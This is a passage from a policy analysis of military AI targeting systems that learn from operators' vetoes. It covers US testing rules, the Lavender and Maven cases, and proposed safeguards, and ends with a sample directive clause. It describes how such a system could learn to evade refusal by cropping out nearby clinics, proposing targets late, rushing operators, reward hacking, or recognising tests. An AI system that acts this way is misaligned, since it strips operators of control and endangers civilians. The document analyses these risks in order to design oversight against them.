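The US directive requires the armed services to train operators and review that training periodically. In the lorry example, if a new course taught the operator to recognise 80% of lorries, vetoes would return to 16 per 100 and wrong strikes would fall back to 4. But the system would also learn from the new vetoes, and might replace the lorries with another vehicle the operator finds hard to recognise. If the software changed every week, a yearly course would be too infrequent to keep up.

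Operators' training can become outdated even when the software does not learn. In 2017 the destroyer USS John McCain hit an oil tanker near the Strait of Malacca, and ten sailors died. The Navy first blamed the crew, but later investigations found problems with the ship's navigation software (Ding, *Machine Failing*, 2024). The Navy's review criticised designers for adding automation without considering its effect on operators trained on older equipment. The Navy could have retrained the crew when people installed that software, but when a system updates itself, nobody has an installation date around which to schedule retraining.

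### How long operators spend on each target

An operator needs time as well as knowledge to judge whether to use a veto. The best-known figure for review time, which is disputed, is about 20 seconds per target for Lavender, an Israeli system that helped to identify suspected militants in Gaza. +972 Magazine and Local Call revealed the system in April 2024 (Sharma, 2024, *Human-in-the-loop Dilemmas*). *Black Box Warfare*, as quoted by a reader on Schneier on Security, cites reports that Lavender identified more than 37,000 targets and that many operators approved its suggestions in as little as 20 seconds.

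Kahn and colleagues think the early reports that operators had only seconds to decide were probably wrong. Citing later Washington Post reporting, they say Israel's use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence its commanders were willing to accept. If so, the important human decision was where to set the confidence threshold. Adaptation could still cause harm, because a threshold of 80% lets through different targets once the score changes meaning. Neither account is evidence that Lavender learned from its operators' approvals.

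Public figures allow only a rough calculation of how long operators of the American Maven system would have for each decision. Kahn and colleagues report that the 18th Airborne Corps used Maven for targeting with only twenty people. If they shared equally the 1,000 decisions an hour that Army leaders wanted from a unit, each person would have 72 seconds per decision, with no breaks. That may be enough to recognise a tank in an open field, but probably not to find out whether a covered lorry belongs to a farmer. In *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, Oliverio (2026) reports on a September hearing in Washington that also dealt with the speed of AI targeting.

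### The case for letting systems adapt

A system that never learns also weakens its operator's judgment. If the vehicle system proposes the same 16 buses every day, the operator spends time and attention on refusals that require no thought. If the operator has an hour for 100 proposals, each gets 36 seconds. Without the buses, each of the others would get about 43 seconds, including the lorries that need a longer look.

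Adaptation could also help a system carry out the commander's intent more faithfully. Orders cannot list every situation, and a commander's wishes often become clear only from particular cases. If an operator refuses several targets near clinics and the system stops proposing such targets, it is applying the operator's judgment more widely, as a good subordinate would. Vetoes become rarer because the system has learned from the earlier ones, so on this view the number of vetoes is a poor measure of human control.

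Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* offers some support for this position. It argues, about military AI in general, that the real risks come from how people use machines and sometimes over-rely on them, though giving tasks to machines may itself look like ceding too much. None of the experiments above tested whether adaptation lowers workload or brings proposals closer to a commander's intent, so these benefits are unproven, as are the dangers.

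The argument is strongest when people can see what the system has learned. If the software reported that it had stopped proposing vehicles within 200 metres of a clinic, the commander could confirm or reject that rule, and so exercise judgment over many strikes at once. If the lesson exists only as small changes to a million parameters, nobody has approved it. The operator's past vetoes influenced it, but as the farm lorries example shows, that is not the same as exercising judgment.

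The time saved may not go to careful review either. Shereshevsky gives the example of a human-led process that finds 100 lawful targets a year and an AI system that generates 50 a day, about 180 times as many. The law of war permits attacks on such targets but does not require them, and armies have often held back because they lacked the capacity to strike everything. Without that limit, more of the restraint has to come from people refusing lawful targets. A system that learns to propose whatever gets approved would make those refusals rarer.

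### The 2026 revision of US targeting doctrine

The role of the veto in American doctrine may be changing. *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026) reports that in April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new version of its targeting doctrine, which opens the way to greater use of AI in designating targets. The original report is a Bloomberg story based on internal documents. *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?*, a blog post by the company SoftwareSeni, dates that story to 25 June and says the Pentagon has not released the doctrine.

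Secondary accounts differ on how much has changed. *媒体：五角大楼允许AI在未来军事目标选择中发挥更大作用* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, says the doctrine raises the possibility of moving to systems in which AI initiates actions under human control. It adds that humans initiate actions under the current rules, and that the speed of future wars might require fully autonomous systems. A spokesperson for the Joint Chiefs of Staff said the revision resulted from several years of study. SoftwareSeni goes further than Sputnik, saying that humans have already moved from initiating strikes to monitoring them. Sputnik's account is probably the better guide because it is more cautious and includes wording attributed to the doctrine, but only the doctrine's text could settle the matter.

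For a system that learns, it matters whether a human must approve each strike or can only stop strikes that the AI initiates. Required approval puts an explicit "yes" behind every strike. With only a veto, as with Patriot in automatic mode, silence counts as consent whether the operator agreed, was looking at another screen or ran out of time.

Suppose the vehicle system worked that way and still made 20 wrong proposals in every 100, but the operator had time to look at only half of them. The operator would see about 10 of the wrong ones and stop 8. Vetoes would fall from 16 to 8 per 100 proposals although the system had not improved, and 12 wrong strikes would go ahead instead of 4. If the software recorded silence as approval, it would learn from all 12 as examples of good targets.

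## Test and evaluation rules that would cover adaptation

A test result describes the version of a system that the testers tried. When the system changes, the testers can retest it from the beginning or show that the earlier result still holds. Retesting from the beginning takes more trials than most people expect.

### How many trials a test needs

If a system completes n independent trials without a failure, testers can be 95% confident that its true failure rate is below about 3/n. The earlier bus calculation was an example of this rule, with about 3,000 clean checks needed to rule out an error rate of one in 1,000. To reach the same bound, testers need about 4,700 trials if one fails and about 6,300 if two fail.

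One wrong proposal in 1,000 is not a demanding standard, because at 200 proposals a day the vehicle system could meet it and still make a wrong one every five days. The trials must also be independent. Ten frames of the same bus on the same road provide little more evidence than one, so 3,000 frames from 300 video clips might support only a claim of one in 100.

Now suppose a test range can run 60 realistic trials a week, with live drones and real operators, and the system never fails.

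| Time between updates | Trials of each version | Failure rate testers can show |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 3,120 | Below 1 in 1,000 |
| Three months | 780 | Below 1 in 260 |
| One week | 60 | Below 1 in 20 |
| One day | About 9 | Below 3 in 10 |

The test range runs the same number of trials in every row. Testing each weekly version to the original standard would take 156,000 trials a year.

Testers can avoid most of this work if they can show how little an update has changed. Wherever the old and new versions give the same answer, the new one is wrong only if the old one was too. So

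p_new ≤ p_old + d

where p_old and p_new are the two failure rates and d is the share of scenes on which the versions disagree. A computer can measure d by running both versions on recent footage, and nobody has to label the scenes on which they agree.

For example, the two versions might disagree on 60 of 30,000 recent scenes. People spend about an hour checking those 60 and find nine where the new version is wrong and the old one was right. The update has then added failures on about 0.03% of scenes, with a 95% confidence upper bound of about 0.05%. If earlier trials put the old version's failure rate below 0.1%, the new version's is below about 0.15%, though with only 90% confidence, since either bound could be wrong. The testers can't yet say the new version meets the standard of one in 1,000, but they know roughly how far off it might be without running 3,000 new trials.

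This shortcut works only if the old result still holds under present conditions, and a summer result is weak evidence of how the system will perform in snow. Each version must also run with the log of past decisions that it would use in the field. Two versions give "the same answer" only if they also propose a vehicle at the same time and show the same picture. Testers should compare each version with the last fully tested version, because a weekly disagreement of 0.2% could add up to about 10% in a year.

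### What the Pentagon's test manuals require

The Pentagon's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which governs operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, already covers much of this. Testers must state in their plans when, how and how often training takes place, including during tests, and how changes in performance relate to earlier results. The programme manager must write criteria that trigger new tests after fielding. Testers must also support ways to detect drift in the data and to return to an earlier version if problems appear.

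The manual covers AI-enabled systems in general, so the armed services cannot avoid it by buying targeting software separately from their drones, as they might with the directive. But it does not apply to reinforcement learning or generative AI. The department plans to add both when their test procedures mature.

Because of that exclusion, whether the manual applies to the vehicle system depends on how the system learns from vetoes. If it treats each veto as a label for a picture, it is doing supervised learning (learning from labelled examples), which is the manual's main focus. If it instead earns points for completed strikes, it is doing reinforcement learning, which the manual does not cover. Yet rewarding strikes creates the clearest incentive to give operators fewer chances to refuse. The manual also excludes planning tools built on language models. The directive's general testing duties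 still apply to weapons that use these methods, but the manual gives testers no detailed procedure for them.

Two guidebooks from 2025 give non-binding advice on developmental testing, the earlier trials in which engineers look for faults to fix. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) has a section on "dynamic learning", its name for continual learning, which it describes as not yet widespread. It acknowledges that test results for a system that keeps learning give "only a snapshot" of performance. In its example, a vehicle gets stuck on fallen branches and learns to avoid brown surfaces. The change may be barely perceptible, but it could affect how the vehicle drives over any brown ground.

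The section recommends nine methods, including tests after fielding, but does not specify how much change should trigger a new test. The guidebook also leaves out decision aids that do not physically act, so it probably does not cover a separately purchased targeting tool that only proposes vehicles as targets.

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) adds that when a system keeps learning, repeat tests must examine its worst performance as well as its average. This is good advice because a machine-learning model can fail badly on a scene that differs only slightly from one it handles well. A system's average might rise because it improved on a thousand trucks, even though it got worse on school buses. The guidebook also calls for testers to look for reward hacking, but leaves a fuller treatment of reinforcement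 learning to later editions.

### Who would do the testing

The directive leaves many decisions about retesting to the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office has shrunk. Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon's testing-oversight office* (2025) reported that the defence secretary had ordered it cut from 94 employees to 30 civilians and 15 service members. Counts of the earlier staff differ. A letter from members of Congress, published by Senator Warren's office (2026), cites a figure of 126 authorised civilian posts from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, but the posts in a table in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) add up to 89. All three sources give 30 civilian posts after the cut, and GAO's table shows that the number had risen to 45 by January 2026.

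The office also cut the number of weapon programmes it oversees, from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025. On GAO's figures, it had about three programmes per civilian post before the cuts and nearly six just after. If it still oversees 173 programmes, the ratio is now about four, but with 265 it would be nearly six.

Staff told GAO auditors that they had been given more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. They also worried that the armed services might use a fast-track purchasing route, the "middle tier of acquisition", to avoid some operational tests. By February 2026, only 15 of about 110 projects on that route were on the office's list. The Director's staff might therefore never review a learning drone that the Pentagon bought as a rapid prototype.

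Former officials told Defense One that the cuts might weaken the office's second opinions without affecting safety. That may be right for a truck or a conventional missile, since the services run their own tests. It is harder to believe for a system that learns, because the directive sets no threshold for retesting and leaves the Director's staff to judge what each change requires.

Outsiders will find it hard to tell who is right. Scanlon (2026) reports in *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* that by May the office had not sent Congress an overdue report on how the reorganisation had affected testing. By the end of July, the office's unclassified annual reports were also gone from its website, according to Senator Warren's office.

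The White House memorandum of June 2026 gave officials 120 days, until 3 October, to submit standard methods for testing national-security AI, including for keeping high-security systems in service. No public version seems to have appeared by early December, but the methods may exist in classified form, because they were to go to the White House for review and be published only "where appropriate". The memorandum also calls for plans for an AI test range, if Congress provides the money. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* points out that the value of a standard depends on the means of verifying it.

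### Freezing the system during missions

A simple rule would forbid learning during a mission. The model's parameters and its log of past decisions would stay fixed from launch to return, and a technician would confirm this by comparing digital fingerprints of both taken before and after. The operator would work with the same system throughout, and testers would know which version had proposed each target.

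The check takes almost no effort, but the system repeats its mistakes. An operator who rejects a delivery van as a target may have to reject it again every time it passes.

A freeze does not control what the system learns between missions. A unit that flew twenty-minute missions could load dozens of new versions a day without breaking the rule. The rule should therefore also require somebody to test and release each new version. Together, the two requirements turn continual learning into retraining, which existing rules handle much better. Neither requirement helps when the surroundings change, and a frozen system may then get worse faster than one that learns.

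### Approving a range of changes in advance

Officials could instead decide before fielding how far a system may change. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already does this for medical devices. Since 2022, federal law has let it approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with a device. The manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and their benefits and risks. It can then make those changes without a new application, but a significant change outside the plan generally needs one. In guidance finalised in December 2024, the FDA also asks manufacturers to specify whether updates will be automatic and whether they will differ between sites.

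A plan for the vehicle system might let the model learn new camouflage on types of truck it already recognises. It might rule out new types of target, tighter crops and later proposals, and allow at most one civilian vehicle in 500 proposals. The officials would approve a range of results instead of a learning rule, so nobody could argue that whatever the system learned was part of its approved design.

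Test and evaluation rules for systems that learn are harder to apply to weapons than to medical devices. A hospital often finds out later whether a scan showed cancer, but after a strike there may be nobody to inspect the burnt-out vehicle and check whether the software identified it correctly. An enemy may disguise targets to fool the software. The FDA is also separate from the companies whose devices it approves, whereas the Pentagon approves its own weapons.

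The European Union's AI Act has a similar provision for high-risk systems that keep learning after they enter service. Under Article 43, a change does not require a new assessment if the provider specified it in advance and documented it for the first assessment. Article 15 requires developers to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence a system's later inputs. This risk arises when an operator mistakenly approves farm lorries and the system learns from the approvals. The Act excludes AI used exclusively for military purposes, but drafters of weapons rules can borrow its wording. Its duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet, so there is no record of how well they work.

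A range of approved changes catches drift only in what officials decided to measure. If the plan limits wrong proposals but not the time an operator has to look, the system can learn to propose vehicles late and stay within its limits. Writing a good plan also takes a lot of work before anyone knows how the system will behave in the field, and officials in a hurry could approve a very wide range instead.

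### Reviewing operators' answers before training

Another rule would require a reviewer to check operators' decisions before software learns from them. For each veto, the reviewer would record whether the operator had rejected a misidentified vehicle, a real target near a clinic, or a picture too blurred to judge. The reviewer should look at the full, uncropped footage before seeing the operator's answer. Otherwise a misleading picture could lead both of them to the same mistake.

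Approvals need this review as much as vetoes do, because an operator who misses a mistake approves it. An army with forty vehicle systems would collect 8,000 answers a day, and reviewing them all at a minute each would take 17 people working full-time. If operators vetoed a fifth of proposals, about five people could review every veto and a tenth of the approvals, and the army could train only on the reviewed answers. Engineers would then have to count each of those approvals ten times in training, so that the model did not learn that most proposals are wrong.

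The review would catch many bad lessons before they reached the model. It would miss vehicles the system never proposed, since operators gave no answer about them. It also would not prevent a harmful behavior from spreading when managers choose among finished models by counting approved strikes, because no individual label would be wrong.

### Comparing copies with and without vetoes

A matched trial would show directly whether vetoes change a system. Testers would put two identical copies of the vehicle system through the same simulated season. A simulated operator would veto some of the first copy's proposals and none of the second's. The testers would then freeze both copies and run them on the same new scenes. Any consistent difference between the copies would come from the vetoes, because the weather, roads and enemy would be the same for both.

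The testers should measure which vehicles each copy proposes, when it proposes them, how it crops the picture and which operator receives each proposal. They should also vary the simulated operator, because an operator who becomes careless after six hours might teach the system something that an attentive one would not.

Testers would need about 1,800 proposals from each copy to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in wrong proposals from 1% to 2%. One pair of copies is not enough, because chance in training can produce different models from the same data. Ten pairs would show much more reliably which differences were consistent. A scripted operator could supply the 18,000 answers for a 90-day season very quickly, but a human taking 36 seconds per answer would need 180 hours.

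This rule is the best candidate for finding out, before a system is fielded, whether it learns to avoid being stopped. Its main weakness is the simulator. If the simulated operator spends the same time on every picture, the system cannot learn that real operators rush at the end of a shift. Some models can also recognise tests, as the UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026.

### Planting wrong proposals

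The number of vetoes alone can mislead, so testers could add proposals they know to be wrong and measure the share that an operator catches. Airport security services similarly insert images of weapons into X-ray scans of luggage.

Dividing the number of vetoes by the share of planted wrong proposals that the operator catches gives an estimate of how many wrong proposals the system makes. Testers who planted two a day would have 50 after 25 days. If the operator caught 40 of those, the true catch rate would probably be between about 70% and 90%. That estimate is imprecise, but it is good enough to distinguish an attentive operator from one who misses most mistakes.

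The planted proposals must resemble the mistakes the system makes now, so testers should base them on recent mistakes that reviewers have found. If testers planted buses when the system was now wrongly proposing farm lorries instead, operators would appear to be doing very well even if they missed the lorries.

Showing false targets to someone who controls real weapons is also dangerous. Software outside the learning system would have to prevent any strike on a planted proposal, and the system must not learn from the operator's answer to one. Commanders might reasonably refuse to allow planted proposals during a battle, when a few seconds matter. Using them in training shifts would be safer, but operators who expect a test are likely to pay more attention than usual.

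### Training operators again after an update

Operators need to know when the system's mistakes change. Each release could come with a short course that shows operators recent wrong proposals and checks that they can recognise them.

The time operators spend in training depends mainly on how often the system changes. If forty vehicle systems have four operators each, a two-hour course after every quarterly release takes 1,280 hours a year. After every weekly release, it takes 16,640 hours, or the full-time work of about nine people. Few armies would pull operators from their posts that often, which is one more reason to release fewer versions.

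Crews also have to train on the current software. In its guidebook on autonomous systems, the Department of Defense acknowledges that its methods for measuring how people and machines work together assume stable system behaviour. A crew's good score with one version of the software is weak evidence of how it will perform with a later one, so testers should measure the crew and system together again after a large change.

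### Retesting when measured behaviour changes

The directive calls for tests after a change but does not define how large the change must be. A measured trigger would settle this. For example, the vehicle system could run through a fixed set of scenes every week, with a full retest if its answers differed from the last tested version's on more than 1% of them. A full retest could also follow if operators had less time to look or independent reviewers found more wrong proposals.

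This rule would catch changes from retraining, continual learning and stored memory, unlike a rule that applies only when engineers release a new version. It would catch changes in the environment only if testers kept adding recent scenes, which accounts for most of the expense. The scenes must also stay secret from developers, who could otherwise tune the system to pass. The Pentagon's manual on operational testing already requires an independent set of test data that developers do not see.

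Triggers can also give false alarms. If each of ten measures had a 5% chance of a false alarm every week, the chance of at least one in any week would be 40%, and crews would soon learn to ignore the alarms. Lowering the chance for each measure to 0.5% would reduce this to about one false alarm every five months, but testers would then need more data to detect a real change. Someone other than the manager whose programme a retest would delay should choose that balance.

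### Keeping records and restoring earlier versions

Retesting is much more useful if people can return to the version that passed the previous test. This requires saving the parameters, the log and the surrounding software, and recording which version made each proposal. Storage limits do not justify failing to keep these records. If a model takes up 100 megabytes, saving it after every update would fill 20 gigabytes a day at 200 updates a day, but saving it once a day would fill less than 40 gigabytes a year.

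Records let an investigator find out when the system began to propose lorries as targets, and let a unit restore last month's version the same afternoon, but they do not detect faults on their own. Restoring the model but leaving its log in place might not remove the fault, so crews should practise restoring both. They should also expect to lose some capability, because last month's version will not recognise this month's decoys. A commander may have to choose between a version with a known fault and one that misses real targets.

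### A stop that the learning software cannot alter

Some protections should not depend on what the system has learned. The department's guidebook on autonomous systems describes "runtime assurance", in which fixed software monitors the learning system and can force it into a safe state. For the vehicle system, this software could block any strike that an operator has not approved, show the operator at least 200 metres around each vehicle, and allow at least fifteen seconds to look.

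The learning software could not then crop out a nearby clinic or rush the operator, whatever rewards it received. This rule deals with the behaviour that most worries critics of learning weapons, and it works even if nobody notices that the system has changed. However, some targets will leave before the fifteen seconds are over. A gun that defends a ship against missiles could not wait that long, so the limit has to suit the weapon.

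An outer layer works best for limits that engineers can define exactly, such as time, area and the need for approval, but it cannot determine whether a covered lorry belongs to a farmer. In the guidebook, the department says that defining safety boundaries and checking them in real time is a significant challenge.

The outer layer also needs its own tests. The guidebook describes how experts examined an uncrewed aircraft controlled by a neural network, after the mandatory safety reviews but before its test flights. They found another 50 safety-critical issues, which led to 49 changes in the test procedures. The limits meant to keep the aircraft within safe flight were inadequate, and some procedures for handing control between people and software were ambiguous. The outer layer of a weapon, which people rely on to stop it, could have the same faults.

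### Whether the rules would slow an army down

The main objection to these rules is that armies need to change their software faster than they can test it. If an enemy changes its decoys every six weeks and a full test takes two weeks, an army loses a third of each update's useful life to testing, and its soldiers spend those two weeks fighting with software that the enemy has already learned to fool. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) reads the White House memorandum as a shift to "speed of adoption first", and the department's January AI strategy treats testing as an obstacle.

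The Pentagon's own testing guidebook for autonomous systems warns that outdated or overly burdensome tests could delay useful learning systems, and that an enemy might exploit a system that could have learned but did not. A rule that required 3,000 new trials for every small update would deserve this criticism.

Most updates do not need a full test. If a computer finds that two versions disagree on 60 scenes out of 30,000, a small team can check those scenes in an hour and release the new version the same day if that version is within its limits. Engineers can also run a new version beside the old one on live video before anyone acts on its proposals, which gives testers current data without withdrawing a working system. If a larger update cannot wait, a commander could use it only far from civilians until the tests finish.

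Involving testers earlier would also help. In December 2025, GAO made 13 recommendations on weapons testing, including that the Pentagon involve testers in acquisition strategies and test in repeated short rounds. The department agreed fully with seven and partly with five. According to Senator Warren's office, it had not addressed any of the recommendations by August 2026.

These replies do not fully resolve the conflict. Quick comparisons are least reliable when the enemy has just done something new, which is also when commanders most want an update. Some untested releases will save lives, and units at war would quietly ignore a rule that banned them all. It is better to allow such releases for a short time, with a named person responsible. The quick methods also need people to maintain the scenes and examine the disagreements, so further cuts to test staff would make updates slower or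 less safe.

### A sample clause

A new paragraph in Section 3 of the American directive could combine most of these rules. Matched trials and planted proposals belong in the test manuals, which the department can revise more easily than the directive as methods improve. The numbers in square brackets are starting points for the Director to adjust for each weapon.

> **Systems that change in use.** This paragraph applies to any autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon system, and any software that proposes targets for one, whose parameters or stored records can change after fielding. The software need not itself be a weapon system.
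>
> (1) The owning Component will keep the parameters, and any records of past operator decisions that the system uses, fixed during each mission. A named official will approve each new version before use.
>
> (2) Before fielding, the DOT&E will set measurable limits on how far the system may depart from the last fully tested version in the targets it proposes, the information it shows operators, and the time operators have to refuse.
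>
> (3) The Component will check the system against these limits before each release and at least every [30] days. If the system exceeds a limit, the Component will restore a tested version or suspend use until the system passes new tests with trained operators.
>
> (4) Qualified personnel will review operator decisions before the system learns from them. The Component will not treat an operator's silence as approval.
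>
> (5) The Component will ensure that learning software cannot alter the means operators use to refuse or stop an engagement.
>
> (6) If the need is urgent, a combatant commander may authorize a new version for up to [14] days before the checks in (3) are complete. The commander will record the reasons and notify the DOT&E within [48] hours.
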